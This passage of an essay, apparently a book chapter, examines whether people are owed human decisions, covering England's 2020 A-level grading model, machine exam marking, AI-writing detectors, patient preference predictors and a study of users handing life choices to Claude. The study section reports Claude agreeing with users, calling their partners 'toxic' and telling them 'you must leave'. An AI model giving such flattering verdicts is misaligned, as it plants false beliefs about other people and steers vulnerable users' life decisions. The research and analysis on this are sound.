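Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that there should be a general right to a human decision. He is mainly concerned with states, which can deny people benefits or detain them. He observes that people design and train machine-learning systems, so some human involvement is nearly always present. A meaningful right would therefore have to require a person to step in after the machine has assessed a particular case. Huq considers several reasons for such a right and rejects each as a general justification.

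Accuracy is an unpromising reason for a right to a human decision, because machines make fewer errors overall than humans on many tasks that both can do. In 2018, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents. The people who took over found defective pipes far less often.

Huq also objects to a right to take part in the decision. He argues that appearing before an official can itself be humiliating, particularly if the official is hurried or takes a dislike to you, and that some people might prefer an impersonal machine. He also thinks a hope for mercy can't support a right, because nobody is entitled to mercy. These arguments challenge Susienka's view that people are owed a human judgement as a form of respect, because they show that a human decision can be disrespectful. They don't show that a machine's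 decision can express the respect she has in mind.

The hardest case for Huq is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq accepts that human review helped her, but he treats whether a general right to human review would improve the system over time as a separate question. An agency might, for instance, prevent more mistakes by spending its money on better records instead of reviewers.

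Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that also meets standards of due process, privacy and equality. *A Right to a Better Decision*, The Regulatory Review's commentary on his article, describes this as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) reject the assumption that machine judgement must be better because human judgement is so flawed. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

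Calibration in the ordinary statistical sense would not have protected Taylor. A system that gives 1,000 people each a 5 per cent chance of being ineligible is perfectly calibrated if 50 of them are, but it could still have confused one of them with somebody else. Testing can show how often a system is wrong, but finding an error about a particular person often requires information from her. Huq's right would therefore work best alongside a right to an explanation and an appeal, and his reference to due process allows for both.

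Huq also thinks machines should not be used for decisions that require morally charged judgements, or where there is nothing suitable to predict. Supporters of the tool position would welcome this limit, and the first part of it is close to Robbins's view that machines should not make evaluative judgements.

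## Exam grades set or marked by machine

A wrong exam grade can cost someone a university place or a job. In August 2020, England used a statistical model to set most of its A-level grades, then abandoned it within days. This is the best-known case of a machine grading pupils, though the model was not generative AI. Software now also marks written answers and flags work that a student may not have written.

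### How the 2020 model produced a grade

On 18 March 2020, the education secretary cancelled that summer's exams to help fight Covid-19. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, a report by England's exam regulator, Ofqual, explains that pupils would instead receive the grade they would most likely have achieved. Pupils usually take GCSEs at 16 and A levels at 18, and universities use A-level grades to decide whom to admit.

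Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Because some schools would probably be more generous than others, Ofqual decided to give a school's past results in a subject more weight than its teachers' grades wherever it thought this would predict results better. For most A-level classes, the model then worked roughly like this:

1. It calculated what share of the school's pupils had received each grade in the subject over the previous three years.
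2. It adjusted those shares if this year's pupils had done better or worse in their GCSEs than earlier pupils.
3. It gave out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
4. It adjusted the grade boundaries so that national results stayed close to those of earlier years.

The first two steps amount to

*P* = *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

where *P* is the predicted share of pupils at a given grade and *C* is the school's past share. National data supply *q* and *p*, the shares to expect from the GCSE results of this year's pupils and of earlier ones, and *r* is the proportion of this year's pupils whose GCSE results are on record. The formula does not include the teachers' grades. They counted fully only in very small classes, and partly in classes of up to about 15.

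Suppose a school enters 20 pupils for history. Over the past three years, nobody has got an A* or an A, 10 per cent have got a B, 30 per cent a C, 40 per cent a D and 20 per cent an E. This year's class did about as well in its GCSEs as earlier classes, so the model gives two Bs, six Cs, eight Ds and four Es. The best pupil has written A* essays for two years, and her teachers rank her first. She gets a B, unless the national adjustment moves her up. Her own GCSE results hardly help, because they are only one of the 20 sets of results used to calculate *q*. She would have got an A* with the same rank at a school where a tenth of pupils usually get one.

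An email released under freedom of information law, reported by John Dickens in *Schools Week* (2021), had warned that pupils would "be judged on their schools' prior attainment and not on individual merit" and that the model would penalise improving schools. Ofqual had considered including trends of improvement but decided against it because it thought this also risked unfairness.

### Why the government withdrew it

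The model lowered about 39 per cent of teachers' grades in the A-level results published on 13 August, nearly all by one grade, and raised about 2 per cent. Pupils who had lost university places protested. The exemption for small classes, which are more common in private schools, made the model appear to favour the privileged. Scotland had already dropped similar adjustments. On 17 August, the government gave way, and pupils received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records.

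The model did what officials had designed it to do, although Boris Johnson, the prime minister, later blamed a "mutant algorithm". The education secretary had asked for national results similar to those of earlier years, and Ofqual had consulted on the model's aims, which 89 per cent of respondents supported. Before results day, Ofqual told schools in a letter that the coming adjustments were evidence-based and that it would publish the model's precise details only with the results. Schools therefore couldn't check how the model affected a particular pupil until she had her grade.

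The model did address a real problem. Once teachers' grades counted, well over a third of A-level entries received an A* or an A, compared with about a quarter in 2019. Pupils whose teachers graded cautiously were at a disadvantage, and universities had to find room for many more successful applicants than planned.

The complaint was about accuracy, but also about pupils having no influence over their grades. Exams also produce wrong grades, but a pupil who sits one can do better than anyone expected. In 2020, the history pupil could do nothing to earn her A*, because the grade depended on the results of earlier pupils at her school. Cancelling the exams had already taken away her chance to prove herself, but her teachers could at least have judged her on the essays they had read.

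### Machines that already mark alone

Ofqual does not count models like this as AI. Its AI policy limits the term to systems that can adapt beyond their original purpose and make decisions without a person (Ofqual, 2024). Ofqual also excludes software that marks answers against a list set by human experts, so a computer may be the only marker of a fill-in-the-blank test.

Even simple marking software can give many people wrong results. Software of this kind marks the listening and reading parts of IELTS, an English test that people take for visas and university entrance. According to Ofqual, it marked 93,865 responses wrongly between August 2023 and September 2025, and 62,794 people received incorrect results for part of the test. For 21,717 of them, the correction changed the overall score, usually upwards and almost always by half a point on a nine-point scale.

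There were 7.7 million tests in that period, so the software gave a wrong result in fewer than one in 100. Human markers might well have made more mistakes, but their mistakes would have varied, and a colleague might have noticed them. The software made errors for two years before the exam body, Cambridge English, found out. Ofqual fined Cambridge English £875,000 in June 2026, and the company also spent more than £6 million on corrections, compensation and other measures. Nobody argued that the software was to blame, and, as in the Air Canada case, the organisation that used it was held responsible.

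### Texas's automated scoring

Texas uses a more sophisticated system for STAAR, its state school tests. A redesign gave the tests six to seven times as many questions that require written answers. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state had hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 but expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year. The state education agency built the system from 3,000 answers that people had scored in two rounds, from which the software learned to score as a human would. A spokesperson told The Gatesville Messenger that it measures features such as grammar, spelling, paragraphing and sentence variation, as well as aspects of an answer's meaning.

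The software scores every answer first. According to the Texas Education Agency, human scorers then score at least 25 per cent of the answers, and the state uses their scores to monitor the software. These include answers on which the software has low confidence. The agency's own study, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, found that the software did badly on the low-confidence answers, which is reassuring because it suggests that the right answers were going to people. The study also reported that every question met the agency's standards on a random sample. This is a better check because a random sample can catch answers that the software scores wrongly but with high confidence.

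The software therefore has the final say on up to three-quarters of answers unless someone objects. Educators and students can ask for a rescore, according to ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*. When Dallas schools asked for thousands of tests to be rescored, about a third of the scores went up (Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*). Texas judge Scott Brister wrote that rescoring shows whether the machine and a human agreed but "not necessarily which one was 'right'".

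Two people would also have disagreed about some of the answers, and a district is likely to choose tests that it thinks deserved higher scores, so the results can't be applied to the whole state. Still, a third is a lot if the scores matter to the pupils. The state could have two more people score each disputed answer, without telling them the earlier scores, and see which score they support.

### How often AI and people agree

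Language models can mark an essay without training on that essay question. There is little evidence that they do it well, and most of it comes from people with a stake in the answer.

In New Zealand, the state qualifications authority uses AI to mark the reading, writing and maths tests that pupils must pass for the main school qualification. It claims that the AI agrees with human markers more than 80 per cent of the time. According to a September 2026 paper for the secondary teachers' union, reported in the Otago Daily Times article *'AI should assist teachers, not replace them'*, this is at least as good as the agreement between two humans, but on complex work AI agrees with people much less than they agree with each other. The authority has cut the number of people checking the tests from 100 in 2024 to 34, a reduction of about two-thirds, similar to that in Texas.

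The e-Assessment Association, which promotes technology in exams, cites a project in which AI agreed with carefully checked benchmark marks more than 91 per cent of the time, across tens of thousands of answers (*The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*). It gives no comparable figure for human markers. Jonas Flodén's *Grading exams using large language models* (2025) reported much weaker results on master's-level exams, where ChatGPT gave the same grade as the teacher 30 per cent of the time and a neighbouring grade 45 per cent. Flodén thought two teachers might differ as much. He used GPT-3.5, which is now far out of date.

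A fair test of AI marking compares it with human marking of the same kind of question. In 2018, Ofqual estimated how likely candidates were to get the grade that a senior examiner's marks would have given them. The figure was about 96 per cent for one maths qualification but only 52 per cent for one that combined English language and literature. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from most AI studies, which compare marks for single answers rather than whole grades. But they suggest that 80 per cent agreement might be poor in maths and excellent in English.

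Raw agreement can also flatter a marker. If 80 per cent of pupils pass a test, a machine that passes everyone will agree with a perfect examiner 80 per cent of the time. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Two markers who each pass 80 per cent of pupils at random will agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree 80 per cent of the time, kappa is about 0.38, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

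A program may also agree closely with examiners by relying on the wrong features of an answer. If good essays tend to be long, a program that counts words will agree with examiners fairly well until pupils learn to pad their essays. *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual (Williamson, 2026), argues for similar reasons that agreement with human marks isn't enough. An exam board also needs evidence that the marks reflect the knowledge or skill the exam is supposed to test.

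### The case for machines

Examiners get tired, and their standards drift over a long pile of scripts. A machine doesn't tire, can return marks in minutes, and has no information about a pupil's manners or siblings. Favouritism is a problem when teachers grade their own pupils. Simon Burgess and Ellen Greaves compared teachers' assessments of 11-year-olds in England with the same children's results in externally marked tests, and found that teachers tended to underrate some ethnic groups, including black Caribbean pupils.

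However, exam boards already prevent most favouritism by sending scripts to examiners who don't know the pupils. AI can also introduce its own bias. Williamson notes that several studies have found that AI's marking accuracy varies between demographic groups.

As with diagnosis, the argument from consistency is weaker for generative AI, because a chatbot may give the same answer 14 marks in the morning and 16 in the afternoon. An exam board could have the chatbot mark each script several times and average the results, but averaging wouldn't correct an error it makes every time.

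AI could make marking more consistent without replacing examiners. If an examiner and an AI each marked 1,000 essays separately, and a senior examiner reviewed the 100 on which they differed most, the exam board would catch many human mistakes with perhaps a tenth more human work. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) calls AI promising for such checks and for training markers. But using AI this way adds to the cost of marking, and many exam bodies are attracted to AI mainly because it would let them use fewer markers.

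### Who may mark in England

Ofqual has held since September 2023 that exam bodies may not use AI as the only marker of a student's work. Its rules define an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking" (Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*). When Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026, it said its approach "remains the same" (BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*).

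Most of Ofqual's reasons against AI marking are about the present state of the technology, although its definition makes marking sound like a decision that cannot be delegated. Ofqual considers AI "nowhere near ready" for high-stakes marking "for the moment", because of bias, inaccuracy and the difficulty of explaining its marks. Ian Bauckham, the head of Ofqual, said in July 2026 that AI is "not actually as good as you might think" at marking (Dyson, 2026, *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*). Williamson accepts there are principled arguments for allowing AI marking in high-stakes exams under the right conditions. A much better system could therefore lead Ofqual to change the definition.

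The word "sole" also leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Teachers in England mark some coursework that counts towards A levels and GCSEs, and in November 2026 a row broke out over guidance from the exam boards' joint council that lets teachers use chatbots to help mark it. Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at a London school, called the guidance absurd. He complained that it doesn't restrict which chatbots teachers may use, and that teachers haven't been trained to mark with them, according to Amar Ujala's *ब्रिटेन में गजब का नियम* (2026). The council replied that AI must never be the "sole or primary" means of marking, according to Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*.

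That would be hard to enforce. A teacher with 30 essays can ask a chatbot for marks, skim each essay and change two of the marks. She is formally the marker, but the chatbot has done most of the marking. Exam boards check a sample of each school's coursework, which would reveal badly wrong marks but not how the teacher arrived at them. A school could require teachers to record their own marks before seeing the AI's, as doctors could with a diagnosis, but the teachers would then save little time.

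### When a score becomes an accusation

In autumn 2024, Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, submitted an essay on Christianity and Islam. His professor ran it through Turnitin's AI-writing detector, which estimates how much of a text a machine wrote, and it rated the essay as entirely AI-generated. Newby said he had written it with help only from a tutor in a university programme for students on the autism spectrum. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) reports that he received a zero and had to take a course on plagiarism, and that a second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion. According to *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat*, the university's report on the violation did not detail how the detector had reached its score.

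Newby appealed to the university, lost, and sued. Newsday reported that Judge Randy Sue Marber ruled on 28 January 2026 that the university's finding was "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university to clear his record. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* said the court had found that he didn't use AI, but the words Newsday quoted mean only that the university had no good reason to conclude that he did.

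A Turnitin score is the share of a text that the detector attributes to AI, so a student whose essay scores 100 per cent may still be innocent. Turnitin has claimed that the detector wrongly flags fewer than 1 per cent of human-written documents and misses roughly 15 per cent of AI writing. Suppose the rates are exactly 1 and 15 per cent, and a university checks 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 1,000. The detector will flag 850 of those and 90 honest ones, so about one accusation in ten will be false. If AI wrote only 100 of the essays, the detector will flag 85 of them and 99 honest ones, so more than half of the accused students will be innocent. A university seldom knows how many of its students' essays AI wrote, so it seldom knows what share of its accusations are false.

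Error rates vary widely between detectors and between writers. Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers and found that on average they wrongly flagged 61 per cent, apparently because the essays used simple vocabulary. The same detectors rarely flagged essays by American schoolchildren. Newer tools can be much better. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas reported in 2025 that the best of the commercial detectors they tested almost never flagged human writing or missed AI text. That is a good reason to use a better detector, but students can learn to disguise AI text, and even a very accurate tool will wrongly flag some honest students if universities use it on millions of essays.

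In April 2026, Ofqual advised exam bodies to treat AI detection tools as evidence but not as the sole basis for a finding, according to Digital Watch's *England's Ofqual advises awarding bodies on AI risks in qualifications*. The law firm Steptoe gives universities similar advice and says students should be able to challenge the detector's reliability at a hearing. Students need that chance because it is hard for them to prove they didn't use a chatbot. Drafts, notes or a tutor's account can help, but only if someone is willing to look at them.

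### The teacher in the loop

In LBC's *Pupils who use AI to complete coursework face ‘life-altering’ penalties, Ofqual says*, Bauckham calls teachers' knowledge of their pupils the "most powerful weapon" against cheating with AI. A teacher may notice that an essay is far better than the pupil's earlier work. That is only a reason to ask questions, because pupils do improve, and a teacher may be readier to believe that some pupils have improved than others. Bauckham also expects AI use to become harder to detect, and wants more supervision of coursework or a formal link between coursework and an exam. Schools would not need to rely on a detector if pupils had to discuss their essays with an examiner.

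Teachers' knowledge of their pupils is a stronger reason to rely on them in everyday teaching than in marking final exams. In everyday teaching, a teacher has to decide whether a poor essay shows confusion, laziness or a bad week at home. For final exams, exam boards use examiners who don't know the pupils, because familiarity can distort a mark.

A second reason to keep teachers involved is that pupils should be able to get an explanation of their marks and challenge them. In Queen's University's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It's an Ethical Position*, Benjamin Kwan, a radiologist who studies the use of AI to assess trainee doctors, wants a "teacher-in-the-loop" for every such decision and opposes letting a tool alone decide who passes. The article adds that people can ask a biased assessor for her reasons, while a biased score may look as if it followed the rules. As with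 court rulings, a chatbot's stated reasons for a mark may not be the real ones, but an examiner can reread the script and change the mark. A right to that second reading would protect pupils whether a person or a machine marked the script first.

Teachers also learn from marking. The New Zealand union argues in its paper that marking deepens teachers' understanding of standards and of how pupils think, and that many teachers get to know their pupils through it. If they stop marking, they may lose the skill to notice when a machine is wrong, as the Polish colonoscopy doctors may have done. This is a good reason for teachers to mark some work themselves, though hardly all of it.

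### Feedback and final grades

Singapore's education ministry has built an AI tool, Markly, that comments on pupils' essays. The Straits Times' *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* describes how Ghazali Abdul Wahab, an English teacher, marks three to five scripts in detail so the tool can learn his style. It then suggests comments on content and language, which teachers can edit or reject before pupils see them. His class had reached its sixth draft of a short piece in two weeks, and he estimates that marking six rounds by hand would have taken almost a whole term. Markly can also give grades, but he leaves that feature off.

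This is a good use of AI even if some of its comments are poor. Without it, most pupils would have had feedback on only one or two drafts. A pupil who gets a bad suggestion can ignore it or ask the teacher the next day. The teacher's review may become hasty by the sixth round, but little depends on any single comment.

If a marking error turns a pupil's A-level grade from an A into a B, a university may give the pupil's place to someone else before a review corrects the grade. The EU's AI Act treats software that evaluates what students have learned as high-risk, but the risk depends heavily on how the result is used. Williamson proposes requiring more evidence as the stakes of an assessment and AI's influence on its outcome increase. By that standard, a school could let AI comment on practice essays now. An exam board that wanted AI to decide grades used for university admission would need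 evidence for each subject and type of question, and enough examiners to re-mark disputed scripts before universities fill their places.

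## Life choices and end-of-life decisions

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband is handing over her own decision, whereas a bank, court or exam board hands over decisions about other people. She can also ignore the answer. Most of the objections in the earlier cases concerned people whom a machine judged without their agreement, so those objections don't obviously apply to her.

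### How often people hand over a choice

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product with its own data. One of its own models filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as requests for help with code, and another rated the rest. More than 95 per cent of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels.

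The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to believe something false, let the AI judge what is right or good, or let it make choices that depend on their values. Repeatedly asking Claude what to say to a partner can count as handing over such a choice, but asking it to fix a spreadsheet doesn't. The rates below for the last two categories come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

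| Level | Handing over moral judgements | Handing over choices and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for the AI's opinion (1 in 70 conversations) | Asks about small decisions, such as whether to send a message now (1 in 47) |
| Moderate | Regularly asks the AI to judge, for example, whether they are a good person (1 in 210) | Hands over some significant decisions (1 in 113) |
| Severe | Systematically relies on the AI's moral judgement (1 in 2,100) | Hands over many decisions in different parts of life (1 in 6,000) |

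Severe cases were therefore rare, but the risk was much higher in personal conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three kinds, according to the paper. In one pattern, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told them "you must leave". Anthropic stresses that Claude was not pushing people towards these decisions. The users asked for verdicts and usually accepted them.

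These ratings measure the potential for harm, because researchers can't tell from a single conversation what the person did next. Someone who types "tell me what to do" may ignore the answer, or may follow it, regret it and never come back to say so. Signs that people had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about 270 in the sample. Typically, a user regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. Sharma and colleagues think the true number is higher. They found no sign in this sample that anyone had adopted a moral judgement that wasn't really their own, but a person who had done so might not know it.

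The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up ratings than average, but ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's advice against their own values. People may therefore like a confident verdict when they receive it but not after they act on it, which is a problem for companies that train models on users' immediate reactions. However, when Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score possible replies during training, it neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged replies that took over the user's judgement.

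The risky conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether people were relying on Claude more, had become more willing to discuss personal problems, or had changed what they chose to rate.

### Following a wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a tool such as a calculator, where the person still directs the reasoning. Cognitive surrender is closely related to automation bias but refers to a broader habit of handing over one's reasoning to a machine.

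Their three experiments used seven short questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with access to ChatGPT could consult it as much as they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed it to answer some questions correctly and to give the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, to others.

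In the first experiment, which involved 359 people, those without AI answered 46 per cent of the questions correctly. Those with access to AI answered 71 per cent correctly when it was accurate and 32 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about 80 per cent of the time.

The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reported this as people accepting wrong AI answers 80 per cent of the time, but that figure counts only the questions on which they consulted the AI. Many would have made the same mistake without AI, since the group without it got more than half of the questions wrong. The fall in correct answers from 46 to 32 per cent is a better measure of the harm.

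Following the chatbot could still be sensible. If it is right with probability *q*, people with access to it will do better overall than people without it when

71*q* + 32(1 − *q*) > 46

which is true if *q* is above about 36 per cent, assuming that they go on using it in the same way. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational" when the machine is better than the person. It is more worrying that people with access were more confident in their answers (77 per cent, against 65 per cent without it), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

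In the third experiment, some participants earned a small payment for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the wrong answers the chatbot gave them, compared with 20 per cent in the other group. This remedy is hard to apply to life choices, because nobody can tell a woman just after she leaves her husband whether she was right, and there may not be a right answer. The experiments therefore show how readily people accept a chatbot's reasoning on puzzles, but not how they treat its advice about a marriage.

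More direct evidence comes from a 2025 trial by Luettgau and colleagues, one of two that Sharma and colleagues cite on the effects of sustained AI use. Participants readily followed personal advice from AI, but the advice had no discernible long-term benefit for their well-being. This result is not evidence that the advice harmed them.

### Whether to leave a marriage

Suppose Maria has been married for twelve years and has two children. Her husband lost his job last spring, and since then he has barely spoken to her except to argue about money. After one of these arguments, she describes it to a chatbot and asks whether she should leave him.

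One chatbot replies that he is manipulating her and that she must leave. It has only her account, given on a bad evening, which can't show what he is thinking. In the Claude conversations that risked giving users false beliefs, those beliefs were most often about what another person thought or felt, and the most common cause was that the AI simply agreed with the user. Sharma and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that flattering AI made people less willing to repair a conflict.

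A second chatbot asks whether she is afraid of him, and whether she would want to stay if he found work. It explains how courts in her country divide property and decide where children live. It lists alternatives such as counselling, a trial separation or waiting six months, describes as fairly as it can how the past year may have looked to him, and then leaves the choice to her.

The second conversation gives Maria information that the verdict left out, may help her find out what she wants, and prepares her to explain her decision. She owes her husband and children reasons, and they could not reasonably accept "the chatbot told me to" as one. The argument that someone must answer for a decision therefore applies even to a choice that is legally hers alone.

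But the second conversation takes longer, and she may be exhausted and want somebody to say what they think. If she mentions that her husband has choked her, a balanced list of alternatives would be dangerous, and the chatbot should tell her plainly to get to safety and explain how to find help. Sharma and colleagues agree that immediate safety should come first in a crisis.

A firm answer can also help someone who is stuck. In an experiment that the economist Steven Levitt published in 2021, people who couldn't decide about a major change, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, tossed a coin. Those whose toss favored the change were more likely to make it, and were happier six months later, than those whose toss favored no change. The participants were undecided volunteers, so the result may not apply to most marriages. Still, it suggests that some people think for too long, and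 a chatbot that only asks questions could keep them thinking even longer.

Questions and alternatives can also steer Maria. If the second chatbot asked only about her husband's failings, she would probably reach the first chatbot's conclusion while believing she had reached it on her own. In one respect, that would be worse than being told the verdict openly, because she could argue with an open verdict.

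The Next Web describes an app called Moot that combines the two approaches. Five AI personas debate a user's life choices and then vote on them. The debate might show Maria considerations she had missed, but the vote still gives her a verdict. A four-to-one vote also looks like agreement between independent advisers, even if a single model plays all five personas.

Maria would risk less by accepting a verdict about a job. Pay, hours and prospects are easier to compare than two possible futures for a family, and she can usually look for another job if the new one is bad.

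### When the patient can't be asked

Some patients can no longer make their own choices or explain what they want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Paramedics revived her, but her brain had gone too long without oxygen. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and is fed through a tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

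In many countries, relatives in this position must try to choose what the patient would have chosen, which may differ from what they would prefer or think best for her. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* calls this principle substituted judgement. The standard is hard to meet. Researchers test relatives by giving healthy people or patients imaginary medical situations, asking what treatment they would want, and asking their relatives to guess the answers. A 2006 review by Earp's co-author David Wendler and two colleagues found that relatives were right about 68 per cent of the time. Many relatives also find the responsibility very distressing.

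Wendler and Annette Rid proposed in 2014 that a statistical model could help. The model would use a survey of many people's treatment preferences to predict a patient's wishes from characteristics such as age, sex and religion. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* sets out the usual objection, that such a decision should reflect the patient's own values and not those of people who resemble her statistically. S might accept the feeding even if most women her age would refuse it.

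The personalised version would train a large language model further on material by or about the patient, such as her emails, social media posts and medical records. This material could also include her responses, while she was well, to questionnaires or games that made her choose between, say, a longer life and less pain. The model would estimate which treatment she would want, how strongly she would want it, and how much she would want her family to decide.

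### How accurate would it be?

When Earp and colleagues made this proposal, nobody had built or tested such a system. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that their own prototype is still unfinished. A group that includes two critics of the idea, Starke and Jox, has built a similar prototype using somewhat different methods. It predicted people's preferences with up to 70.6 per cent accuracy.

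That is about as accurate as relatives, though the two figures come from different studies with different people and questions. Accuracy alone can also be misleading. Suppose that of 100 people in S's condition, 70 would refuse tube feeding and 30 would want it. A program that always answers "refuse" is right 70 per cent of the time, but if doctors followed it, the other 30 would die against their wishes. A fair test would report wrong "refuse" and wrong "continue" answers separately, because withdrawing treatment by mistake is much harder to put right than continuing it.

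Nobody can check the prediction for a real patient like S, because she can't say whether it is correct, and if doctors withdraw treatment she never will. Patients who recover can be asked, but what they went through may have changed their minds. Tests on healthy people who imagine being ill are the best substitute available, but people don't always choose in a hospital as they said they would in a survey. Predictions by relatives are equally hard to check.

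A predictor could still be useful in S's case even if it were no better than the average relative. Her husband and parents disagree about a choice between two options, so one side must be wrong, and a prediction based on her own words might help show which. But a tool that is right 70 per cent of the time overall would probably do worse in cases where the people who knew the patient best can't agree.

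### Is the model's answer really hers?

People write social media posts for an audience, and a post from ten years ago may express a view the writer has since abandoned. A healthy 20-year-old who jokes that she would rather die than live on a ward hasn't made a medical decision. Earp and colleagues would let people exclude sources they consider unrepresentative, and would give more weight to answers about health than to, for example, shopping habits. These measures help people who plan ahead, but S had not done so, and the material she left behind might never mention anything like her condition.

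Some critics also argue that a machine can't respect a patient's autonomy because it doesn't appreciate her reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that we don't ask this of relatives. If S had told her husband, a month before her heart stopped, that she would never want to be kept alive by a feeding tube, he could report it without understanding why. This reply works for the husband because he is a witness to what she said, but it works less well for a model that infers her wishes from unrelated emails. A doctor can ask the husband when she said it and what they had been talking about, but a language model's explanation of its prediction may not describe how it actually made that prediction.

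Someone might also object to any machine searching her messages to find out how she would want to die, even if she does not mind what it predicts. If the use of a predictor is voluntary, she can refuse it in advance. For patients who never said whether they would accept one, Earp and colleagues list several options, including asking the relatives for permission and not using a predictor at all, but take no position on which is right.

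They propose that, at least at first, relatives with legal authority should keep it and choose how much weight to give the prediction. Others argue that a more accurate and less biased predictor should replace the family. Earp and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 22 per cent of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what a patient wants. Most people may therefore care more about getting the treatment they would have chosen than about who chooses it, but the survey doesn't show that they would accept a machine instead.

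Relatives may have little real authority even if the final decision is theirs. Language models can give confident answers without good evidence, and an exhausted husband is poorly placed to question them. Earp and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest that the system should display its uncertainty. They also hope that a prediction would ease relatives' distress, which it might do when it confirms what they already believe. But if S's husband believes that she would want to live and the model gives an 80 per cent chance that she would not, he has to overrule it or act against his own knowledge of her. Either could be harder to bear than deciding without the prediction.

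### Choosing to defer

People have always let others make some of their decisions. A believer may follow her priest's advice about her marriage, and many patients ask their doctor to choose a treatment. Sharma and colleagues think such deference becomes a problem when it leaves someone with false beliefs or leads her to act against her own values, but they don't regard it as harmful in itself.

If Maria decides to trust a chatbot after considering whom to trust, following its advice is an exercise of her autonomy. She may have good reasons, such as a family that takes sides or a priest who would tell her to stay with her husband whatever he did. A chatbot that kept refusing to give an opinion would be imposing its maker's view of how adults should make decisions. It might be better for the chatbot to ask whether she wants a verdict and, if she does, to give one along with the reasons for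 it and what remains uncertain.

The comparison with priests and doctors also counts against the chatbot. A believer knows roughly what her priest's values are and presumably shares them. Doctors have professional duties to their patients. Maria could go back to either adviser a year later and ask them to account for their advice. She is unlikely to know which values shape a chatbot's advice, and the company may have replaced the model within a year.

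Whether a person is deferring by choice also depends on whether she could stop. Some of the Claude users handed over almost every decision and said they couldn't think for themselves. It is hard to call this autonomous, even though nobody forced them. Someone who asks for a verdict once, compares it with her own view and follows it is much more clearly deferring by choice.

Unlike Maria, who can change her mind about the chatbot tomorrow, S can't withdraw her trust from a predictor. She therefore has to give permission beforehand and specify what the model may read and whether its prediction or her husband's view prevails if the two differ. Without that permission, the argument that people may choose to defer doesn't support letting the model decide, and its prediction is at most evidence for her family to weigh.

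In a response to the original proposal, Ballantyne and Style suggest using the predictor while the person is still well. It would draft an advance directive, a document setting out the treatment she would want, and she would correct and approve it. Most people never write one, partly because imagining the situations it has to cover is unpleasant, and correcting a draft may be easier than starting with a blank page. If she read the draft carefully, the model's prediction would become her own decision. She might well approve it without reading it carefully, but she could still revise it for as long as she was able to decide for herself.
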